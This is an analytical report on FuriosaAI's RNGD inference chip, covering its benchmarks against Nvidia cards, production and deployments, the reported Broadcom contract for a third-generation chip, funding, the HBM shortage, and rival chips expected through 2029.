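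In September 2025, at the opening of OpenAI's South Korean office, FuriosaAI ran gpt-oss-120b on two cards at 5.8 milliseconds per output token, or about 172 tokens per second. Park (2025) explains in *Serving gpt-oss-120b at 5.8 ms TPOT with two RNGD cards* that the priority was the fastest response for one user. Each card used well under 180 watts.

The model sends each token through 4 of its 128 experts per layer, so it uses only about 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights per token. The two cards could read those weights in 3.4 milliseconds even at two bytes each, and the expert weights take only about half a byte each. Memory bandwidth therefore wasn't the main limit overall. Park writes that the expert weights loaded at close to the highest bandwidth the hardware reaches in practice, so much of the remaining time probably went to smaller steps between the large reads.

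The Korean press reported that RNGD supports MXFP4, the model's 4-bit format, in hardware. But Park says MXFP4 didn't exist when FuriosaAI designed RNGD, so the engineers wrote software that uses existing circuits to convert the weights to larger formats before the calculation. Storing the weights in MXFP4 saves memory and bandwidth, but the arithmetic doesn't run at a 4-bit rate, so the demonstration doesn't support the 4-bit speed at which FuriosaAI apparently rates the new chip.

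The demonstration came weeks after OpenAI released the model and long before the SDK supported it. FuriosaAI now publishes gpt-oss builds for one card and for four. The 120b model needs at least 60 GB of memory, more than a single card has, so its standard version must be the four-card build, which uses twice as many cards as the demonstration did.

A chip that is fast for one user may not have high throughput across many. In tests of the same model by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 produced 28,526 tokens per second per chip while giving each user 187 tokens per second. With one user, RNGD produced about 86 tokens per second per card. Most of that 330-fold gap comes from the difference in the number of users, so it can't be used to rank the chips. RNGD's throughput with many users is more relevant to hyperscalers, but FuriosaAI didn't report it for this demonstration.

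### Twice the users per kilowatt

In April 2026 FuriosaAI claimed that RNGD could serve 1.8 to 2 times as many users per kilowatt as the RTX PRO 6000, a 600-watt Nvidia card that uses graphics memory instead of HBM. FuriosaAI's *RNGD outperforms RTX Pro 6000 with the latest SDK* (2026) counts how many users can each receive at least 20, 30 or 40 tokens per second.

FuriosaAI's *RNGD serves up to 7.4× more SLO-compliant users than RTX Pro 6000* (2026) appears to be an earlier version of the post. It has the same date but much higher figures, from 2.2 to 7.4 times. It used minimum speeds of 30 to 50 tokens per second. At 50, four RNGD cards served 3.4 times as many users as four GPUs, and multiplying that by the 2.2-fold difference in server power gives roughly 7.4. The revised post leaves out the 50-token target.

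Counting users served above a minimum speed can make small differences in speed look much larger. With a batch of 32, a FuriosaAI software update raised total output from about 750 to 1,100 tokens per second, or from 23 to 34 per user. If the minimum is 30 tokens per second per user, the old software falls short with 32 users and the new software meets it. FuriosaAI reports that the number of users it could serve rose from 5.8 to 47.5, an 8.2-fold increase, although speed at a batch of 32 rose by only 47%.

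At 30 tokens per second, the two cards performed almost equally. FuriosaAI calculated that a 15 kW rack could serve 474 users with five RNGD servers or 187 with two GPU servers. That is about 95 users per RNGD server and 94 per GPU server. Nearly all of RNGD's advantage per rack comes from the servers' power figures, which are 3 kW for the RNGD server and 6.6 kW for the GPU server.

The choice of a 15 kW rack also helps RNGD. Five RNGD servers use all of that power, while two GPU servers leave 1.8 kW unused, so RNGD serves 2.5 times as many users per rack. A 20 kW rack could power six RNGD servers or three GPU servers, which would reduce the advantage to about 2 times.

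FuriosaAI and Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for managing AI hardware, later compared the same two cards using the power they drew. FuriosaAI's *Benchmarking RNGD on Backend.AI* (2026) reports that RNGD drew 30% to 44% less power than the GPUs, whereas the server figures from April would imply about 55% less. RNGD reached 95% of the GPUs' throughput with 256 requests at once, and its throughput per watt was 1.3 to 1.5 times that of the GPUs across all loads.

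This is the best available estimate of RNGD's advantage over a recent GPU. Lablup is a commercial partner of FuriosaAI, so the test isn't independent, but its result is less favorable to RNGD than FuriosaAI's own claim. Lablup's software managed the RNGD cards but not the GPUs, which would more likely have slowed RNGD than helped it.

RNGD did especially well on time to first token. With up to 32 requests, it stayed under one second, while the GPUs took more than 2.9 seconds. An agent that makes many short calls in sequence would benefit at every call.

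FuriosaAI has since gone back to using server power figures on its product page. It claims that RNGD produces 1.66 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GPU at 37 tokens per second per user, based on 3 kW for its own server and 6.5 kW for the GPU server. Those figures imply that eight RNGD cards produce about 77% as many tokens as eight GPUs at that speed.

Rojas (2026), in *A Seoul chip startup closed a $620 million round this fall*, objects that FuriosaAI compared RNGD with a workstation-class part, the RTX PRO 6000, and not with Nvidia's top data-centre accelerators. FuriosaAI answers that customers running models of this size see that class of part as the best value, which is a fair reason for the comparison. But the new chip is for hyperscalers, who can buy GPUs with HBM and much faster networks, so they can learn little from a win over the RTX PRO 6000.

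### Independent results

There appears to be no official MLPerf result for RNGD. FuriosaAI (2024) says it submitted results for its first chip three weeks after receiving the silicon, so it knows the process well. Choi and Yoon (2024), in *Beyond Just Hardware*, compared RNGD with Nvidia's L40S on the older GPT-J model in an MLPerf scenario, but marked the result as unverified by MLPerf.

*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory survey of accelerators, includes RNGD. The researchers are independent of FuriosaAI, but they collect peak speeds and power ratings from public material and don't run the chips.

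FuriosaAI now offers potential customers direct access to a server, on which they can measure power at the wall. This makes outside testing much easier. Testing a large mixture-of-experts model with many users would be more informative than another comparison on Qwen3-32B.

### Production and orders

In January 2026, FuriosaAI began receiving its first 4,000 mass-produced cards, according to ZDNet Korea. Asus assembled the cards. FuriosaAI planned to make about 20,000 cards over the year, and in late July it said it was on track to do so.

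ServerNews gives a 2027 target of more than 40,000 units. *퓨리오사AI, NPU 내년 '4만장' 2배 증산…엔비디아 독점에 도전* (이, 2026) reports 40,000 to 50,000, citing industry sources. FuriosaAI has said "2-3x more volume", which probably means 40,000 to 60,000.

These production figures don't show how many cards customers have bought. A startup may build stock ahead of orders, since it can't win large customers without cards to deliver. ZDNet Korea mentions one purchase order, which an affiliate of a large Korean company placed in early January, but doesn't name the buyer or give the quantity.

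FuriosaAI's entire 2026 output of 20,000 cards would need about 7.5 megawatts in full servers. The cards have a combined memory bandwidth of 30,000 TB/s. If the new chips reach their bandwidth target, 625 of them would match that total, which is about two or three of the systems FuriosaAI now plans to build.

### Services that use RNGD

Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, has offered RNGD through its cloud since 20 July 2026, according to FuriosaAI (2026). The cards are for its data centre in Dongtan, south of Seoul. Samsung SDS confirms that customers can rent one, two, four or eight cards at a time. The service is commercial, but neither firm has disclosed how many cards it uses or how many customers rent them.

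RNGD's best-documented use is on Daum, a South Korean web portal. FuriosaAI's *Furiosa RNGD powers AI-generated overviews for millions of users on Daum* (2026) reports that the chip generates about 500 million tokens a day for Daum's search summaries, using a model from the Korean company Upstage.

That is an average of 5,800 tokens per second. In FuriosaAI's April benchmark, four cards produced about 1,500 tokens per second with 64 users, or 375 per card. At that rate, 16 cards could handle the average load. Upstage's model may be faster or slower than Qwen3-32B, and search traffic has peaks, but a few dozen cards would probably be enough. The Daum deployment is good evidence that the software can handle live traffic from a public service, but it doesn't show that FuriosaAI can run a very large installation. In July, FuriosaAI was hosting the service on its own infrastructure, with a move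 to Samsung SDS planned.

FuriosaAI describes the throughput on Daum as "H200-class" but doesn't say how many cards it compared with how many GPUs. Nvidia's H200 has 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than three times RNGD's, so a single RNGD card is unlikely to match it when generating long answers for many users at once.

LG has been slower to adopt RNGD. It hadn't yet deployed the chip in production when FuriosaAI announced the successful trial in July 2025, according to Converge Digest. By September 2026, *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화* (권, 2026) listed LG AI Research and Samsung SDS as commercial users. LG CNS, the group's IT services company, planned to start by verifying the technology on its own AI agent platform, according to Asia Business Daily's *Applying FuriosaAI Renegade NPUs to "AgenticWorks"*.

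### Planned systems and memoranda

The largest announced project is a data centre in Stockholm. Jo reports that FuriosaAI will supply more than 8,800 cards, or 44% of its planned 2026 production. FuriosaAI (2026) uses more cautious wording, stating that I/ONX, an American company that builds AI systems, "plans to deploy" 1,800 cards in the first phase and more than 7,000 in later ones.

The first 2 megawatts should start operating in early 2027. In August 2026 the developer had only recently broken ground, and the partners still had to finish technical validation and plan the supply of cards. The 8,800 cards have therefore not been installed, and it is unclear whether they are a firm order. Their combined power rating is about 1.6 megawatts, or 11% of the site's planned 15, and the same servers will contain GPUs for training and other work.

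FuriosaAI has also been installing servers at an Equinix data centre in Lisbon. FuriosaAI (2026) describes these as a way for European companies to evaluate RNGD, so they are closer to a demonstration site than a large deployment. In November, Rojas counted only Korean companies among the confirmed users.

On 4 November 2026, AMD announced a memorandum with FuriosaAI and MangoBoost, a Korean company that makes data processing units (chips that handle network and storage traffic). According to 심 (2026), the three will study how to combine AMD's processors and GPUs with FuriosaAI's accelerators and MangoBoost's chips. They aim to have a reference system running in Seoul in 2027. 심 mentions no purchase of RNGD cards, and a reference system may consist of only a few servers. FuriosaAI probably benefits mainly from the chance to show that RNGD can work alongside the GPUs many customers already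 own.

### From eight cards to hundreds of chips

The new chip will reuse RNGD's architecture and much of its software, so part of RNGD's record applies to it. With RNGD, FuriosaAI has shown that the architecture works in silicon, that its compiler can run modern models on it, and that the company can bring a chip with HBM to mass production.

The largest RNGD server has 12 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while 256 of the new chips would have about 12,300 TB/s, roughly a thousand times as much. The tests that compared RNGD with GPUs used only four cards.

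Delays that are tolerable on RNGD would severely limit much faster chips. Suppose LG used 16-bit weights, so that each token took 10.7 milliseconds for reading the weights and 6 milliseconds for other work. Four of the new chips could read the same weights in 0.33 milliseconds. If the other work still took 6 milliseconds, one user would get 158 tokens per second instead of 60, only 2.6 times as many despite 32 times the bandwidth. Faster arithmetic and a better network should reduce the 6 milliseconds considerably, but tests on RNGD can't show by how much.

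In LG's trial and the gpt-oss demonstration, the cards split each layer between them. A system with hundreds of chips would also spread whole experts across the chips, which creates all-to-all traffic. Park wrote in October 2025 that FuriosaAI was still optimising this method. K-EXAONE, the largest model FuriosaAI has validated, runs on only four cards, so it provides little evidence of how well the software can balance busy and idle experts across many racks.

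Efficiency could rise or fall. RNGD runs at only 1 GHz, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. Energy per operation rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so 10% more voltage means about 21% more energy. The 2nm process will offset at least some of this. The new system could also waste less power outside the accelerators, which account for less than half of an RNGD server's rated power, but it will need network switches and almost certainly liquid cooling.

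Testing RNGD across several servers could provide better evidence. In April 2026, FuriosaAI's *RENEGADE 2026 Summit* (2026) announced work with MangoBoost to connect servers through a 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) network, aiming for throughput to grow in proportion to the number of servers. This is a slower scale-out network, so a good result wouldn't prove that the new scale-up network will work, but the test would show whether FuriosaAI's software can coordinate more than eight cards. The company hasn't published any measurements from this work.

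## Reported price, funding and memory supply

FuriosaAI and Broadcom have not published the terms of their contract. Most of what is known about its price and who will buy the memory comes from Korean press reports that cite unnamed people in the chip industry, some of whom may work for competitors of either company.

### How much the contract may be worth

According to TrendForce, ZDNet Korea reported in May 2026 an industry estimate that put the contract in the "KRW 200 billion range". The estimate is not attributed to any named person or company. The Korean phrase was most likely 2000억원대, which covers 200 billion to just under 300 billion won. Reporters use the suffix 대 the same way for smaller sums. For example, *세미파이브, 美 팹리스와 703억원 AI칩 계약 '역대 최대'* (박, 2026) uses 700억원대 for a contract of 70.3 billion won. So even if the estimate is right, the price could be almost 50% above 200 billion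 won.

The range is roughly $140 million to $210 million at about 1,450 won per dollar, the rate 박 used in July 2026. The won has since risen, and the same range would be $150 million to $230 million at October's rate of about 1,320.

This deal is very small for Broadcom. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion from May to July 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *'엔비디아 라이벌' 브로드컴, 3분기 매출 40조…4분기 전망은 기대 하회*. That is about $180 million a day, roughly the value of the whole contract.

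The contract that 박 describes allows a rough price comparison. Semifive, a Korean chip-design company, agreed in September 2026 to develop an AI inference chip for an American startup for $52 million. The startup supplies only the specification. Semifive does the detailed design, packaging, testing and software, and takes the chip to mass production. Broadcom's reported price is three to four times as high, although FuriosaAI brings its own architecture and software. But Semifive's chip uses LPDDR6, a cheaper kind of memory that doesn't need HBM's advanced packaging, and 박 mentions no network for joining hundreds of chips. Much of the price difference could be because FuriosaAI's chip is harder to develop.

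The estimate probably covers development and perhaps the first samples, but not mass production. At an assumed price of $1,000 per stack of HBM, the memory for 10,000 chips would cost $120 million, more than half the reported contract value. The memory for 50,000 chips would cost $600 million, about three times the contract value.

### How FuriosaAI can pay

FuriosaAI had raised $246 million by July 2025, according to Verdict's *FuriosaAI targets up to $500m funding for AI chip expansion*. The reported contract equals 57% to 85% of that. FuriosaAI had already spent much of the money by the time it signed, since it had developed two chips and started mass production of RNGD. Its sales were too small to cover the shortfall. Revenue in 2025 was 5.74 billion won, or about $4 million, according to 권 (2026), in *정수기부터 英 AI 인프라까지…K-팹리스, 실제 공급 늘린다*, and even a 200 billion won contract would be about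 35 times that.

FuriosaAI therefore probably signed expecting to raise more money. Verdict, citing Bloomberg, had already reported that the company was seeking $300 million to $500 million, partly for the third-generation chip. Customers usually pay for chip development in stages as the design passes agreed milestones, so FuriosaAI may have owed only a small part of the price in May.

FuriosaAI raised $620 million (820 billion won) in the round that closed in October 2026. The reported development contract would take 24% to 37% of that. The company also plans to spend the money on RNGD production and software, and hasn't said how much will go to the new chip. The round appears to be enough for the development contract, but it wouldn't also pay for large-scale production, because the HBM for 50,000 chips alone would use nearly all of it at the assumed memory price.

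FuriosaAI could fund production with advance payments from customers or by selling shares to the public. 권 gives the second half of 2028 as the company's target for a stock market listing. The first engineering samples are due before then, so investors would probably know by the listing whether the chip works. If the samples had serious faults, FuriosaAI would need more money to revise the chip just as money became harder to raise.

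### What a turnkey contract buys

In a turnkey contract, one supplier turns the customer's design into finished, tested chips: it does the physical layout, books factory capacity, buys the memory and arranges the packaging. 전 and TrendForce's account of ZDNet Korea's reporting both call Broadcom's service turnkey, but neither FuriosaAI nor Broadcom has confirmed that Broadcom will buy the memory. 머니투데이's account of FuriosaAI's Korean statement lists chiplet technology, circuit designs and networking as what Broadcom provides, and doesn't mention buying parts.

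FuriosaAI could instead have bought these services separately. It would have hired a design firm for the layout, licensed the network and memory circuits, ordered wafers from TSMC, bought HBM from a memory maker and paid another company to assemble everything. This can be cheaper, because no single supplier adds a margin to all the parts. But FuriosaAI would have had to coordinate the work itself. If finished packages failed, the suppliers could blame each other, and FuriosaAI might have to pay for the ruined memory. A turnkey supplier can take on some of that risk, depending on the contract.

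Broadcom's margin on finished chips could cost FuriosaAI more than the development fee. If the wafers, memory and packaging for one chip cost $20,000 and Broadcom adds 30%, the margin is $6,000 per chip, or $300 million for 50,000 chips, which is more than the whole reported contract. FuriosaAI would have to recover this from customers who can also buy from Nvidia, so the margin could make the chip too expensive to sell even if development is cheap.

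### Is Broadcom worth the premium?

TrendForce, citing ZDNet Korea, reports that unnamed industry sources say Broadcom charges prices meant for giants such as Google, although its technology is little better than its competitors'. TSMC made about 95% of Broadcom's wafers in the first half of 2026 and does the final packaging of its AI chips, according to 조, in *580억→2300억달러…브로드컴 AI 폭증에 삼성 HBM·2나노 '잭팟' 기대*. Broadcom's competitors can use TSMC too, which gives the criticism some support.

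In 2025 Google also brought in the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek for a new version of its TPU, partly because MediaTek cost less than Broadcom, according to TechPowerUp's *Google Teams up with MediaTek for Next-Generation TPU v7 Design*, which relays a report by The Information. Google reportedly also chose MediaTek for its strong relationship with TSMC, apparently because it cared about access to factory capacity. Google was to design the core of the chip while MediaTek handled input and output, a split fairly similar to the one between FuriosaAI and Broadcom. Google also kept working with Broadcom.

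The criticism seems weaker for networking. Broadcom designs its own Ethernet switches and the matching circuits inside the accelerator, while FuriosaAI has never connected more than eight cards in a product. A cheaper supplier might do the layout equally well, but FuriosaAI might still need to find a network for hundreds of chips.

Unnamed industry sources cited by 전 give a different reason for paying Broadcom's high price. They think FuriosaAI chose the turnkey service because Broadcom can secure scarce supplies, including HBM and capacity at the most advanced factories. A startup that orders a few thousand wafers has little bargaining power with TSMC, whereas Broadcom can order for many customers at once.

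조 reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company had secured the wafers, substrates (the boards that packages are built on) and HBM for its 2027 target of $115 billion in AI chip revenue. But customers' orders already exceed that target, and Broadcom still has to find more capacity for 2028, when it expects AI chip revenue of $230 billion. FuriosaAI won't have samples before 2028, so the supply Broadcom has secured will mostly go to other customers' chips.

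FuriosaAI would also have to compete with those customers for Broadcom's attention. In October 2026, Broadcom arranged $63 billion of financing so that the American AI company Anthropic can lease Broadcom accelerators and network equipment, with deliveries from 2027. 황 (2026) reports in *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* that Broadcom also agreed to bear part of the loss if the equipment falls in value. The financing is more than 270 times as large as FuriosaAI's reported contract. If memory ran short, Broadcom would have strong reasons to supply its largest customers first, unless FuriosaAI's contract guarantees it a share. Neither company has mentioned such a guarantee.

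### Broadcom's interest in startups

ZDNet Korea's sources describe the FuriosaAI deal as part of a wider effort to win chip startups, with Rebellions and DeepX reportedly considering similar arrangements. Later reports link both firms to other companies. DeepX is developing its next chip on Samsung's 2nm process and wants to supply the first customers in June 2027, according to 권. Rebellions' chief executive met Nvidia's Jensen Huang in August 2026. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the talks covered cooperation, investment and an acquisition, according to 이, in *'K-반도체' 대표주자 리벨리온, 엔비디아와 손잡나…박성현 대표·젠슨 황 회동*. Rebellions confirmed the meeting but wouldn't discuss its content. Neither development rules out work with Broadcom, but of the three firms, only FuriosaAI has a confirmed deal.

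Broadcom's results also don't fit well with the sources' explanation that it turned to startups because high prices had driven away other customers. Its AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year. Three contracts of $200 million would add $600 million over several years, about 1% of the $58 billion that Broadcom expects from AI chips in 2026 alone and hardly enough to replace a large customer. Broadcom more likely sees startups as cheap bets, because they pay for the engineering, and if one of the chips sells well, Broadcom earns much more from producing it and selling switches to go with it.

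### Twelve stacks per chip in a shortage

An unnamed person in the AI chip industry told 전 that HBM has practically disappeared from the market, that even large companies struggle to get it, and that it is unclear how a startup could. Getting enough for the new chip is especially hard because each one needs 12 stacks, while an RNGD card needs two.

| Third-generation chips | HBM stacks | Total memory | Stacks compared with RNGD's planned 2026 output |
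|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 0.58 million GB | 0.3× |
| 10,000 | 120,000 | 5.8 million GB | 3× |
| 50,000 | 600,000 | 28.8 million GB | 15× |

The comparison assumes 20,000 RNGD cards, which need 40,000 stacks. It understates the problem because each new stack holds twice as much memory and, at FuriosaAI's target speed, must be among the fastest on sale. FuriosaAI would also need spare stacks to replace those lost in assembly. If assembly ruined 15% of the packages, 10,000 working chips would take about 141,000 stacks.

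A FuriosaAI representative said the memory supply problem would "naturally" be solved if competitive architecture and software made the chip commercially successful. This reasoning is partly circular, since FuriosaAI can't sell chips in volume without memory. Memory makers also plan production well ahead, so FuriosaAI may have to commit to large purchases before it knows how well the chip sells.

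The memory shortage is a bigger threat to mass production than to the engineering samples, which need little memory, perhaps a few thousand stacks for a few hundred chips. If a hyperscaler tested the samples and wanted 50,000 chips, it could pay in advance or use its own contracts with memory makers. The shortage might also ease. South Korea aims to double its memory production capacity within five years (Kim, 2026, *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom*), though much of that increase may come too late for a chip due in 2028.

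FuriosaAI said in October that it had secured the memory and manufacturing capacity it needs to expand, according to Báo Mới's *FuriosaAI huy động 620 triệu USD, mở rộng sản xuất chip AI*. The statement refers to its plans for RNGD, which uses the older HBM3, so it doesn't show that FuriosaAI has secured HBM4 or HBM4E for the new chip.

### What Samsung's agreement with Broadcom could change

On 24 July 2026, Samsung and Broadcom announced more than $200 billion of cooperation through 2030. Kim, in Bloomberg, calls it a contract Samsung has won. The Korean reports call it a memorandum of understanding, which usually states what two companies intend without obliging them to buy or sell anything. The companies published the total and the areas of cooperation but no specific products or delivery dates, according to 조, so "memorandum" seems the safer description.

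Reports also differ on what Broadcom will buy. Kim writes that the agreement focuses on manufacturing at 2nm and below. In *브로드컴 AI 매출 1160억달러 전망…삼성전자 HBM·파운드리 '기회'*, 박 (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects memory to make up 90% to 95% of Broadcom's chip purchases from Samsung over the next five years. If those purchases total $200 billion, Broadcom would buy at least $180 billion of memory, or an average of at least $36 billion a year.

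The memory part of the agreement is what matters for FuriosaAI, because it plans to have TSMC make the new chip. Samsung already supplies Broadcom with HBM4, and it sent customers the first samples of HBM4E in May. Under the agreement, it will supply HBM for Broadcom's AI accelerators, according to 아시아투데이's *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 2000억 달러 규모 ‘차세대 AI 인프라’ 협력*. If that includes chips that Broadcom produces for startups, FuriosaAI could get memory through Broadcom without negotiating with Samsung. At the assumed price of $1,000 per stack, the memory for 50,000 FuriosaAI chips would take up only 0.3% of the $180 billion.

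There is no public sign that Broadcom has promised FuriosaAI any of this memory. 아시아투데이's detailed account of Samsung's statement doesn't mention FuriosaAI, and 박 names Google and Meta as the main companies Broadcom designs accelerators for. Broadcom signed with FuriosaAI two months before the Samsung agreement, so any promise would have to be in the FuriosaAI contract or in a later, unpublished one.

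Samsung's memory might also affect the chip's speed, because Samsung's HBM4E would fall short of FuriosaAI's bandwidth target at its stable speed. FuriosaAI would need stacks that run reliably close to their maximum speed, or equally fast ones from another supplier. Broadcom's larger customers may want the same stacks.

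## The 2028 schedule and the chips it will compete with

FuriosaAI has promised only engineering samples for the first half of 2028. If the new chip then takes as long as RNGD did to go from samples to mass production, it will reach mass production in the second half of 2029, about three years after the GPUs whose specifications it beats most clearly.

### From finished design to mass production

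After the designers send off the finished layout (tape-out), the factory makes masks and builds up the circuits on the wafer layer by layer, which takes months on an advanced process. Packaging adds more time, especially with 12 memory stacks. If manufacturing and packaging take five months together (a rough assumption), FuriosaAI and Broadcom have to tape out between August 2027 and January 2028 to meet their target.

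The first chips to come back are called first silicon. Engineers check that they power on, test each part of the circuit and try to run a model. If the chips work well enough, customers get engineering samples. They then run their own models, measure speed and power, and see whether the hardware survives continuous use in their servers. This stage, called qualification, can take a large data-centre operator many months.

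If anyone finds a fault that software can't work around, the designers have to correct the layout and wait for new wafers, which could easily delay the chip by half a year. Mass production starts once the design is stable and someone has committed money for wafers, memory and assembly.

### How long RNGD took

Paik dates the start of RNGD's development to 2022. The later steps went as follows:

| Date | Milestone | Months after first silicon |
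|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First chips arrive from TSMC | 0 |
| July 2024 | First chips go to early-access customers | 2 |
| August 2024 | FuriosaAI unveils RNGD at Hot Chips | 3 |
| October 2024 | A multinational company in Seoul receives servers | 5 |
| January 2026 | FuriosaAI has its first 4,000 mass-produced cards | 20 |
| July 2026 | Samsung SDS starts renting out cards | 26 |

FuriosaAI wrote in August 2024 that RNGD booted less than a week after it arrived and ran Llama 3.1 in early June. (Meta didn't release Llama 3.1 until late July, so this was probably an earlier version.) At the time, the company hoped to make RNGD widely available in early 2025. At the end of 2024, customers were still testing samples, and FuriosaAI (2024) promised mass production "for 2025 availability". The cards came roughly a year later than originally planned.

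FuriosaAI's wording made RNGD's progress hard to follow. The company wrote in *Tech giants begin RNGD sampling* (2024) that the chip had already gone "into production this summer", which can only have meant production in small numbers.

FuriosaAI hasn't explained the delay, but its *RNGD Enters Mass Production* (2026) describes work on stabilising the hardware and optimising the software. Demand may also have been a factor. LG didn't announce a successful trial until July 2025, and a startup has good reason to wait for a customer before ordering thousands of cards.

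RNGD took 18 months to go from first customer samples to mass production. The same gap would put mass production of the new chip between July and December 2029, and a commercial cloud service like Samsung SDS's in the first half of 2030. If FuriosaAI managed the six to eight months it originally planned for RNGD, mass production could start between July 2028 and February 2029. The later dates seem more likely, since even Warboy, a much simpler chip, took more than a year to reach mass production.

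The schedule may be faster this time because FuriosaAI has more money, a working compiler and a partner that regularly takes large chips into production. But it also has to deliver a network and racks, which can be late even when the chip is ready. For example, the research firm SemiAnalysis blames a reported one-year delay to Nvidia's Kyber rack on problems with a circuit board inside it (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia replied that its roadmap was "intact", without confirming or denying the delay. The memory shortage could also hold up mass production.

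Money could also become a constraint again. In July 2026, 이 reported that FuriosaAI was drawing up a research and development plan worth at least a trillion won (about $760 million), much of it for the new chip. The plan would cost more than the October funding round raised.

Until the third-generation chip is ready, FuriosaAI will have to rely on sales of RNGD, a design from 2022. According to ZDNet Korea's *퓨리오사AI "올해 2세대 NPU 2만장 양산 목표...제품 공급 시작"* (2026), Paik announced two updates in April 2026: a version with newer memory, and a smaller "RNGD S" for PCs and workstations, planned for around the end of the year. These may help sales, but they also take up engineers' time.

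Like LeMagIT, some other outlets omit most of these steps and describe the sampling as a product launch. 전 gives 2028 as the target for commercialisation. GMT8 Press' *South Korean AI chip startup FuriosaAI collaborates with Broadcom Inc* uses "launching" in one sentence and "sampling" in the next for the same date. Part of the confusion may come from the Korean verb 선보이다, which can mean either showing a product or launching it. ZDNet Korea used the verb in April for FuriosaAI's plans for 2028.

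### Why Jalapeño was faster

OpenAI's Jalapeño, also made with Broadcom, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, according to OpenAI and Broadcom (2026). The summary of their release describes this period as "from design to production", but the body makes clear that it ends at tape-out. When the companies unveiled the chip in June 2026, samples were already running models in OpenAI's lab at the intended speed and power. OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of 2026.

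Adding five months for manufacturing gives 14 months from initial design to samples. FuriosaAI has allowed 19 to 25 months from its announcement with Broadcom and started with an existing architecture, so its date for samples looks achievable by this standard.

The step from samples to deployment is much harder for FuriosaAI to copy. OpenAI is its own customer, so it can test Jalapeño on the models it already serves and commit to large volumes before the first chip arrives. FuriosaAI has to send samples to other companies, wait for their results and then negotiate. Its chip is also harder to build, because it plans to use twelve stacks of memory that has to run close to its maximum speed. Jalapeño has 216 GB of HBM4, probably in six stacks.

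OpenAI also used its own models to speed up parts of Jalapeño's design. FuriosaAI will be able to use better models in 2027 than OpenAI had, but those models can do little to shorten the months a wafer spends in the factory or the time a customer needs for endurance tests.

Jalapeño makes FuriosaAI's network plan more credible. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a design with 128 chips in a rack, connected by Ethernet at 600 GB/s each, and up to 2,048 chips across 16 racks at 200 GB/s each. The switches are Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. If OpenAI deploys this design on schedule, Broadcom will have more than a year of experience with a network larger than the one FuriosaAI needs. FuriosaAI will still have to write its own software for its network.

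### The competing chips

The table compares peak figures for single chips. FuriosaAI's are targets, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Calculation (petaFLOPS) | Power | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI, third generation | 576 GB | 48 | 32, probably 4-bit | – | Samples in first half of 2028 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 | 50 (4-bit), 17.5 (8-bit) | About 1.8 kW | 2026 |
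| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, original plan | 1 TB | – | About 100 (4-bit) | – | 2027, rack reportedly 2028 |
| Nvidia Feynman | – | – | – | – | Mass production reportedly in second half of 2028 |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 23.3 | 40 (4-bit), about 19 (8-bit) | Reportedly over 2 kW | July 2026 |
| Meta MTIA 500 | Up to 512 GB | 27.6 | 30 (4-bit) | – | By 2028 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 216 GB | 15.4 | 13.4 (4-bit), 3.4 (8-bit) | 700 W | First deployment planned by end of 2026 |

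Rubin's compute figures come from Nvidia, and its memory figures come from ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*, which reports the final specifications. AMD publishes the MI455X's memory and 4-bit figures, and its 8-bit figure is the rack total in AMD (2026) divided by 72. The power figures for both GPUs are less reliable because Rubin's comes from earlier guidance reported in 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, and the MI455X's comes from AlgeriaTech News, a small trade site.

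On paper, FuriosaAI's chip would have 2.5 times Rubin's bandwidth and about twice the MI455X's, but no such lead in computing speed. At 4 bits it could do about 670 operations for each byte it reads, compared with 870 for Jalapeño, 1,090 for the MTIA 500, 1,720 for the MI455X and 2,600 for Rubin. This low ratio makes it the best suited to decode of the chips with known figures. In prefill, where computing speed is usually the limit, Rubin could be up to 1.6 times as fast. The advantage would be up to 1.1 times based on the 35 petaFLOPS Nvidia lists for training in the same 4-bit format, which is probably the fairer figure.

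Jalapeño is the hardest of these chips to beat on efficiency, with 22 GB/s of bandwidth per watt of rated power, compared with about 11 for Rubin and 8 for RNGD. To match it, FuriosaAI's chip could use at most about 2,200 watts. Its memory would use an estimated 1,150 of those, leaving about 1,050 for everything else. If FuriosaAI only doubled RNGD's peak performance per watt, the new chip would use 2,880 watts and have 17 GB/s per watt, less than Jalapeño, a 2026 chip. The comparison is crude because a chip that stays closer to its peak speed can produce more tokens from the same bandwidth, but OpenAI also designed Jalapeño to run close to its theoretical limits.

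FuriosaAI's chip may no longer stand out for its bandwidth by the time it is in production. Nvidia's bandwidth rose 2.4-fold in two years, from 8 TB/s with the B200 in 2024 to 19.2 TB/s with Rubin in 2026. At that pace, it would reach 46 TB/s in 2028 and about 71 TB/s by late 2029.

The memory shortage might slow Nvidia down. The company originally announced Rubin Ultra with four compute dies and 1 TB of HBM4E. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* cites reports from June 2026 that suggest Nvidia has switched to two dies. It also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia has tested versions with only 192 or 256 GB, and with HBM4 instead of HBM4E. FuriosaAI's 576 GB would be a large advantage over such a chip, if FuriosaAI can get memory that is scarce even for Nvidia.

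If FuriosaAI repeats RNGD's pace, the chip's main competitor from Nvidia will probably be Feynman, the generation after Rubin. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia durmuyor* predicts that Feynman will use a 1.6nm process, stacked dies and custom HBM, and will enter mass production in the second half of 2028. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC has confirmed the production details.

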